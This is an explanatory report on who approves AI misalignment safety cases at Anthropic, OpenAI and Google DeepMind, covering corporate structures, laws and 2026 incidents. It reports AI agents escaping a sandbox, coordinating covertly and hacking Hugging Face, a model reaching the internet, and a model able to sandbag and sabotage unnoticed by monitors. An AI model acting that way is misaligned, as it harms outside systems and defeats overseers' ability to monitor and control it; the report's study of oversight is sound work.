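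Anthropic's directors are probably less constrained by stockholders' financial interests than directors of an ordinary corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance those interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Twitter's directors would have been obliged to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse such an offer. They could also dismiss a chief executive over safety if they weighed the cost to stockholders and could defend their reasons.

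But a duty to balance also protects directors who let a profitable model proceed despite a doubtful safety case. They could say that they had weighed the risk against the benefits, and a court would be unlikely to second-guess them. According to HeadTopics, Gadinis thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point.

The Trust would become much stronger if enough founders left. According to Libnanews, once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it. The employees' special shares expire at the same time, and the Trust keeps its right to elect directors. However, thezvi suspects that this shift in power will happen only after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

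### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI made 20 concessions to them, in a memorandum of understanding with California and a "statement of no objection" from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026) goes through the concessions one by one. The coalition campaigned against the restructuring, but it cites the paragraph of each agreement on which it relies.

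The Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. (OpenAI calls this stock Class N, a name Anthropic uses for shares with almost no votes.) The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new stock with a vote on directors, change its mission or amend its charter in a way that harms the Foundation. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights. Altman can approve a new version of the Preparedness Framework, but he can't change these rules by himself.

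OpenAI Group's directors also have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. On safety and security, the charter requires them to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. If they reviewed a weak misalignment safety case, they could not lawfully treat revenue from a launch as a reason to accept the risk. They could still argue that moving quickly serves the mission, for instance because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear which decisions the stricter duty covers.

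OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest legal check at any of the three companies. Under the agreements, this committee of the Foundation's board can require OpenAI Group to reduce risks, including by halting a model's release. So if Altman rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, the committee could stop the release without first persuading the company's board to dismiss him. The committee's chair has testified that it has used its authority to delay releases. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, describes only a power of review. Anthropic's Trust has no equivalent power over a model.

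The committee's power comes from a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain calls this power an effective approval right over the company's safety and security actions, but says the public does not know its scope. The agreements make the committee responsible for overseeing model development and deployment, but the remedy they name is a halt to releases. They introduce that remedy with the word "including", which suggests that the committee could order other measures too. The wording of the contract may determine whether the committee could stop a training run or keep a model out of OpenAI's own systems.

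A right to approve releases also doesn't necessarily oblige OpenAI to seek approval. If the contract requires OpenAI to bring every frontier model to the committee before release, a weak safety case will at least reach someone who can refuse it. Otherwise, the committee can intervene only if it learns of the problem in time. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the Foundation board's written resolution on the committee's authority, which might show whether OpenAI has this duty.

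### The committee's members and the two boards

Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, the other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general and former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Christiano joined in September 2026.

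For most of the first year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, though he has the right to observe its meetings. The other Foundation directors served on both boards, including Altman and two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, three of its five members also sit on the board of the company whose releases they may have to stop.

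The overlap has advantages, because a director who attends the company's meetings will hear about a model earlier and understand the downsides of a delay. But the Foundation's board is supposed to appoint, supervise and if necessary remove the company's board, and when almost the same people sit on both, they are supervising themselves. Altman, for example, sits on the Foundation's board, which can replace the company directors who oversee him. To address this, the agreements require directors who hold both seats to have yearly training on the two sets of duties. They also require that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board.

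OpenAI had not named anyone to that second seat when Not For Private Gain published its report in September. Christiano's appointment appears to fill it. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the committee, and would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he has no vote on the company's commercial decisions. He is well qualified to judge whether a misalignment safety case holds up. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

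A footnote at the end of the announcement states that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" Christiano will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This most likely applies to his government job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the US Department of Commerce, so that he is free to deal with those matters at the Foundation. Senior Technical Advisor is close to his title at the Center, and a recusal at the Foundation would defeat the purpose of appointing him, because it would bar him from nearly everything the committee does. OpenAI could have made this clearer.

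A committee of part-time directors also needs staff to read the safety cases. The agreements require the company to supply the Foundation with staff and resources at no charge, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign of anyone dedicated to helping the committee oversee safety. If the committee relies on the company's employees to explain the safety cases, it will be less able to judge when to use its legal power to refuse.

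OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. The Foundation would have to consent in writing to several of the changes that might weaken it. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's contract will both survive the share sale.

### Alphabet and the lost ethics board

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary publicly traded company. There is no trust or foundation above them. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class A shares carry one, and Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which gives them slightly more than half of all the votes. Both sit on Alphabet's board, and if they vote together they can elect all of its members.

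Alphabet's board can replace Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and he can replace Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu or someone above him presumably decides who serves on the unnamed governance function that judges residual risk. No public charter or contract protects that function's members. Page and Brin could shield a reviewer from commercial pressure, since outside shareholders can't outvote them, but nobody can require them to.

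Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation either. Its directors may take safety seriously because a disaster would badly hurt shareholders, and courts give directors wide latitude in judging what is good for a company. But the directors have no separate legal duty to weigh the interests of others whom a misaligned model might harm.

DeepMind's founders wanted a different arrangement, and when Google bought the company in 2014, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never disclosed the board's members. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If that agreement had remained in force and the board had been independent, outsiders would have had more control over the technology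 than Anthropic's Trust has today.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Google merged the laboratory with its Google Brain team in 2023, and Demis Hassabis, who negotiated the original sale, no longer runs it. Google has published nothing to show that the 2014 agreement still binds it. The AGI Safety Council has a similar purpose, but it is an internal body that Google set up and could dissolve.

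### What outside rules require

None of the main outside rules requires an independent person to approve a misalignment safety case. They mostly require a company to choose how it will make such decisions and then do what it has promised.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover their internal governance and how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. The law lets each developer choose who approves, so a developer whose chief executive approves every case alone can comply if its published framework describes that arrangement.

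The law makes some promises enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer fails to follow its framework or makes false statements about its risks. A company that promised review by a particular council in its framework and then skipped it could therefore face a penalty. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the revenue from a new frontier model.

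A company's exposure to penalties under the state law depends on which document counts as its framework. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI can be penalized under that law for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework. It is less clear that OpenAI could be penalized for ignoring the Safety Advisory Group's duties under the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

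SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and breaches of the law, and to update their officers and directors on the reports every quarter. An engineer who thought a misalignment case concealed a catastrophic danger could bring the concern to the board through this channel, even if the chief executive had approved the case under the rules.

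The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on oversight. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and arrange for someone to assure that body that the company's risk process is adequate.

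This comes closest to requiring an independent check, but the body oversees the process, and the Code does not require its approval for each safety case. The signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, and an executive may make that decision on its behalf. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models in many cases, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These evaluators only supply evidence for the signatory's decision.

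The newest of the three is the White House accord that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed on 29 September 2026, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, give a board committee responsibility for them and engage an external auditor. These arrangements are familiar from corporate finance, where an auditor examines a company's accounts and reports to directors but does not run the business. An auditor could find that a company had followed its procedure for approving a safety case even if the argument in the case was poor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke its public promise by overruling its board committee or dismissing its auditor would not be breaking the law.

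## The companies' own accounts of their decisions

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of several decisions to release, pause or withhold a model. Most of those decisions depended partly on whether a model might act against its developer's wishes. Both companies describe their evidence at length but rarely name who made the decision. They usually write that "we" reached a conclusion, which could mean that a committee agreed unanimously or that the chief executive overruled it.

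### Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic practised writing misalignment safety cases before its policy required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Four people put their names to the main report, including Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published with a review by METR. Neither writing nor reviewing the report carried the power to approve it.

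In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The report defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might distort the results of safety research or hide a weakness in important code. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

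Anthropic mainly argues that Opus 4.6 has no harmful aims that it would pursue consistently across many situations while trying to avoid discovery. If that is right, the model is probably not resisting attempts to study it, and the company can put more trust in its other evidence.

The argument begins with Anthropic's expectations before it tested Opus 4.6. People had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, widely and sometimes for high-stakes work, without any significant sign that it was pursuing such aims. Opus 4.6 resembled it in training and ability. Staff had also tried to train misaligned models for research, and found it hard to produce one whose bad behaviour was both consistent and well hidden.

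Anthropic also considered whether its training might have rewarded a model for seeking power. It believed its training tasks were too narrow for that, but it had no precise definition of "narrow". So it gave Opus 4.5 the training code and had it score each reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 on how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or broad attempts to change the world. No environment scored above 18, excluding a few where the grader failed to run.

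Anthropic then tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, studied its internal workings and monitored its early use, and found no evidence of consistent harmful aims. It argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from this kind of examination. It also argued that the model was not good enough at private reasoning or long, complex plans to do ambitious harm while the company was monitoring it.

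Anthropic does not claim that any one of its arguments about motive is enough, and some of them could fail together. If Opus 4.5 had been hiding harmful aims, its good record would be much weaker evidence, and so would its scores for the training environments, because it might not have graded them honestly. Anthropic acknowledges that a model determined not to be caught might do nothing suspicious for months, but thinks this very unlikely at present because it would expect to have seen clumsier failures first.

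The argument from continuity also becomes riskier with repetition. Each model may be similar enough to the last for the earlier model's good record to count as evidence of safety, even though the tenth model differs greatly from the first. Anthropic accepts that the argument works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable and gave no serious warning signs. An approver still has to judge when two models differ too much.

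The company's case against harmful aims that appear only in particular situations was "somewhat weaker", because it depended more on which situations the testers had thought to try. The company relied on monitoring and other safeguards to cover the remaining risk. In its outside review, METR (2026) agreed with the overall risk level but worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the evidence.

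### Who approved the report?

Anthropic wrote the report to the standard of an affirmative case, although it had determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold at which version 2.2 of the policy required one. The policy therefore did not require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the report before release.

The important decision was therefore the finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. In its public log, Anthropic calls this "our determination" and does not say who made it. Anthropic published the report after launching the model, so outsiders could not examine the argument before the launch, though executives may well have seen a draft.

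The report's introduction mentions internal reviewers. Anthropic gave its Stress-Testing Team the full text, including passages it removed from the public version because they were commercially sensitive or might help people misuse a model. Other technical staff could also read these passages. Anthropic planned to ask the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. The introduction does not name the reviewers or an approver.

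Version 3 of the policy made such reports regular and specified who must approve them. Dario Amodei and the officer therefore had to approve the August 2026 Risk Report. Readers can't learn from the policy how confident either of them was, or what their colleagues said beforehand. The colleagues' comments go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a serious objection can reach the directors without becoming public.

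Anthropic has sometimes voluntarily disclosed its own lapses. In October 2024 it said that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval could lead to rushed work. The company deserves some credit for admitting a delay that outsiders might never have noticed, but it assessed the seriousness of its own breach and then loosened the rule it had broken.

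### Anthropic's pause in August

Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests in 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) attributes this to the models accidentally running outside a sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

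The Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require the pause, since Anthropic can choose whether to stop in most situations. The decision is some evidence that the company will give up training time when its models misbehave. It is weaker evidence about the approvers, because the safety staff and the chief executive may have agreed immediately after real break-ins.

### The breach of Hugging Face

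In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

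OpenAI staff made two decisions relevant to approval before the attack. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on those tests.

The people who could have prevented the breach at this stage were responders dealing with what looked like a technical fault. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes deployment decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but the immediate danger came from a test that was already running. A procedure for approving releases does little to prevent this kind of breach if nobody thinks that continuing a test needs approval.

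Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

### OpenAI's August pause and restart

OpenAI said on 18 August that, immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

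On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

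Three OpenAI executives publicly explained the slowdown. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had committed to intervene when its models' capabilities began to outpace its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Mia Glaese, who leads research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with affected work until it met the new requirements. It also quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, as describing "an incredible feeling of urgency".

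Glaese's remark suggests that she was enforcing the stop, and Altman could presumably have ended it, but explaining the decision to reporters does not show who made it. The August post mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee.

The post is clearer about the power of staff below the executives to pause an activity. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't need to persuade an executive first. In June, responders had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is enough reason to stop.

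OpenAI also devoted considerable computing power to the new monitoring, by its own estimate about 20 per cent as much as the model activity being checked. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a method that used less.

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, Business Today reports. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its defences against an attack it already understood. The company also believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the original breach. If so, much of the failure came from not applying existing protections to its own research.

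OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says the run restarted because new safety and security requirements were in place. It does not say who judged those requirements adequate.

That judgement mattered because version 2 of the Preparedness Framework had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level and required OpenAI to halt development until it had one. OpenAI could argue that the August requirements supplied this standard, and that it had not formally designated Astra as Critical when the run restarted, although it had treated that as a real possibility for three weeks. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework was supposed to specify in advance. The objection is fair even if the safeguards were good, because the people who wanted to resume training may also have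 helped decide which safeguards were sufficient.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and announced that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is version 2's test for a release. The announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the board committee or Altman, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group recommended the release, asked for more evidence or objected.

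OpenAI published its argument on 3 September, when it released Astra. It had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. For the second risk, OpenAI relied mainly on the model's alignment, with monitoring as an additional safeguard.

Astra did well in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face breach into honeypots, which gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. In another test, when an automatic reviewer refused to allow an action, Astra never tried to get round the refusal. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour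 as Sol.

The evidence that monitoring would catch misbehaviour was weaker for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions in these tests, and it found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

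These two findings are connected, because a developer partly relies on monitoring to find out how well a model behaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sol misbehaves seriously in 100 tasks and the monitors catch 90. If they flag Astra 45 times, it may have misbehaved in 50 tasks and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved in 100 and been caught only 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI also examined Astra's behaviour directly in other tests, but anyone approving the release had to consider whether some of the apparent improvement came from misbehaviour being harder to see.

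Soon afterwards, on 9 September, OpenAI qualified its evidence by revising the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the detailed document that accompanied the release. It clarified which tests it had built after training and how the honeypots related to both training and the Hugging Face breach. The link to training matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training but behave less well elsewhere. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

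OpenAI made these serious qualifications six days after the release. It does not say in its list of changes who asked for them, or whether the people who approved the release had already considered them. A member of the Safety Advisory Group might have raised the problem before launch, or a reader might have noticed it afterwards.

The system card partly describes what has to happen before a model moves from training into use by staff. OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment tests and a period of restricted use before more employees could use Astra models as coding agents. A model that failed the tests presumably could not proceed, which gives reviewers a firmer basis for refusing than a recommendation would. However, someone still has to choose the tests, set the passing mark and decide on exceptions, and the card's section on internal deployment does not identify who does this.

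### The September stop and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

In one respect, this was a stronger decision than the August pause. The monitoring had worked and the model had gained only limited access, so an executive who wanted to continue could have argued that the safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI stopped anyway. Although public anger about the July breach may have made it harder than usual to continue, the episode is still good evidence that somebody at the company can halt its most important work.

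OpenAI published its proposed rules for training safety cases on 28 September, when the stop was presumably still in force. The restart would therefore have been a natural first occasion to use the proposed dissent report and the three senior managers' vetoes. IT之家 reports how long the stop lasted, but not who ended it or what document they relied on.

That same month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its November post gives this as an example of holding back a model when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". Altman's earlier explanation, that the model would not have served users well, could also be true, since an agent that ignores its permissions is both dangerous and a poor product. OpenAI has not published a Safety Advisory Group recommendation that would show whether Altman accepted a refusal he disliked.

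Unlike the posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, the November post mentions the group and the board committee, but it does not state that either reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Google DeepMind's findings on Gemini

Google DeepMind's public safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed for covert sabotage. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, such a finding usually determines whether the governance function has to consent to a deployment.

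When Google DeepMind finds that a model is below every level, there may be no misalignment approval to report. The staff who make that finding have effectively made the decision, and the framework does not specify who they are. Anthropic's determination about Opus 4.6 was similar, but Anthropic still wrote a safety case.

The finding matters more for Gemini 4 Argon than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google's October 2026 report on Argon uses the tracked level, where the governance function's consent can be necessary even when no safety case is due.

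### What published accounts leave out

The accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 identify the deciders as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated decider | Document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 is below the AI R&D-4 threshold | "Our determination" | Anthropic's policy log |
| 27 June | OpenAI does not need to stop a hacking test | OpenAI's responders | OpenAI's details of the breach, quoted by Not For Private Gain |
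| July to August | Pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks | "We" | OpenAI's post of 18 August |
| 7 August | Astra may have reached the Critical level | "We" | OpenAI's August posts |
| 28 August | Restart the large training run | "We" | OpenAI's post of 1 September |
| Announced 31 August | Halt external hacking tests and pause some training | Anthropic | Anthropic's post of 31 August |
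| 1 September | Astra's safeguards are sufficient for release | "We" | OpenAI's post of 1 September |
| September | Stop training and evaluating the most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI's November post, as reported by IT之家 |
| September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | "We" | OpenAI's post of 18 November |

OpenAI names a decider more specific than the company for only one of its decisions, the one on 27 June, and that decision turned out badly. Companies could reasonably stay silent because naming the people who approved a dangerous technology could expose them to harassment, and because staff may speak more freely in a review if they know their employer won't publish their remarks. But OpenAI could publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, or the number of members who disagreed with it, without naming anyone.

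The companies also choose which decisions to describe. OpenAI can cite a long pause as proof of its caution, and it has little reason to publish a case in which Altman rejected the group's advice. The public doesn't learn of some other refusals for more innocent reasons. Suppose that reviewers object to ten planned releases in a year. In seven cases the developers fix the problem, in two they postpone the release without announcing the delay, and in one the chief executive overrules the objection. The public eventually sees ten releases and no refusals, just as it would if the reviewers had approved everything without reading it.

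Even the company may lose part of the record. OpenAI's staff noticed as early as May that agents were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand its importance. When the agents' activity crashed the service, OpenAI rebuilt it and wiped the board as a side effect. In September the company recommended keeping records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter, The Indian Express reported. Those records would help investigators establish what the agents did. A company would also need to keep equally reliable records of its reviewers' objections and the replies they received for investigators to establish who let the agents continue.

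## Testimony, press reports and lawsuits

Several current and former OpenAI leaders had to answer questions about safety reviews under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk helped fund OpenAI at the start and now runs a competing AI company. He accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust when OpenAI added a profit-seeking structure. OpenAI denied this and said that Musk sued only after failing to gain control of the company, as Gold and Delouya reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). The case, *Musk v. Altman*, was on trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026.

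Sworn testimony is usually the best evidence of what happened inside a company because a witness who lies risks prosecution, although witnesses can still forget or omit things. Documents and admissions are nearly as good on the points they cover. A statement attributed to a named person is weaker, and an anonymous one is weaker still, because readers can't tell what the speaker was in a position to know. An allegation in a lawsuit is a claim the plaintiff has yet to prove.

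### Kolter's testimony

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data "prior to final review", and that this had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

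Kolter therefore testified under oath to two formal requests and an unstated number of delays that the committee caused by asking questions. He is well placed to know, and his testimony is strong evidence that people outside OpenAI's management have held up releases.

The quoted answers do not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. They also do not show whether misalignment was ever the problem, or whether Altman had wanted to release either model on the original date. An executive might easily accept a request for another week of test data but fight a refusal to release a finished model. So the lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked them for anything they would want to resist.

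Kolter also used the word "requested", although the committee can require a halt. He may just have been polite to colleagues, or the committee may never have issued an order by then.

His mention of a "final review" is informative because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether OpenAI must bring models to the committee before release. If the committee often asks for data before a final review, at least some models must routinely wait for one. The testimony doesn't establish that every model does. He spoke of delays to models, which most naturally means delays to their release, and gave no sign that the committee reviews training runs or internal use.

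Kolter had an interest in describing his committee as effective, and his testimony helped OpenAI defend itself against a claim that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. He also testified two months before the Hugging Face breach and almost four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so his evidence doesn't show how effective the committee was during either event.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and indicated that it did not. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. Taylor may not have had oversight in mind, since the question was about research, but his answer strengthens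 the suspicion that the committee has no expert staff of its own.

### Skipped and hurried reviews

In a sworn video deposition shown in court in May, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". This account comes from *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism that relies on a report by The Verge.

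If Murati is right, Altman told her, then a senior colleague, that the safety board's review was unnecessary, but he did not overrule the board. Her answer doesn't establish that the model skipped the review, and she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. However, she was testifying under oath about what Altman had said to her.

Other witnesses made broader complaints. According to Gold and Delouya, directors and executives testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight and had been dishonest with senior leaders. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who played a major part in Altman's brief removal in 2023, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations.

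This testimony is relevant because the approval rules depend heavily on one person. Altman told the court that he and the other founders had believed no single person should be in charge of artificial general intelligence. Yet version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive all final decisions about safeguards. The board is the check on him, but it can do that job only if he gives the directors accurate information.

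Former OpenAI directors have described not being fully informed about safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the joint board had reviewed the test. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of this from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman told the directors the joint board had approved several additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had not approved all of them, according to the book.

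Microsoft at first denied to *The New York Times* in 2024 that the Indian test had used OpenAI's model, then confirmed that it had. The missed review is therefore admitted, but the account of the boardroom still rests on the word of those who gave it. In OpenAI's general reply to the former directors in 2024, Taylor said an outside law firm had found that they did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That may be true, but it doesn't establish whether the reviews took place.

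The evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, comes mostly from anonymous sources. *The Washington Post* reported two months later that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing into about a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One unnamed person complained that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, since a team can complete every planned test and still lack the time to think about a strange result.

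A more recent dispute directly concerns misalignment. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI believes it complied with the law and says the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, the level at which version 2 of the framework asks for safeguards against misalignment before wide internal use. The company read this rule as covering only models that can also work by themselves for long periods, and explained its reading in the model's safety report.

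The watchdog's claim is an allegation, and OpenAI's reading of an unclear passage may be reasonable. But OpenAI interpreted its own rule in the report on a model it was already releasing, and that interpretation determined whether the rule required the misalignment safeguards.

In these cases, someone allegedly tried to avoid the review, held it too late, rushed it, or decided that a rule did not apply. None involved a chief executive overruling reviewers who had formally rejected a model. A veto protects against the problems in these cases only if reviewers also control when a model must come to them.

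### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Reviewers also need someone to prepare the evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) repeated the report on 17 August in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, writing that the team had closed at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its initial public offering.

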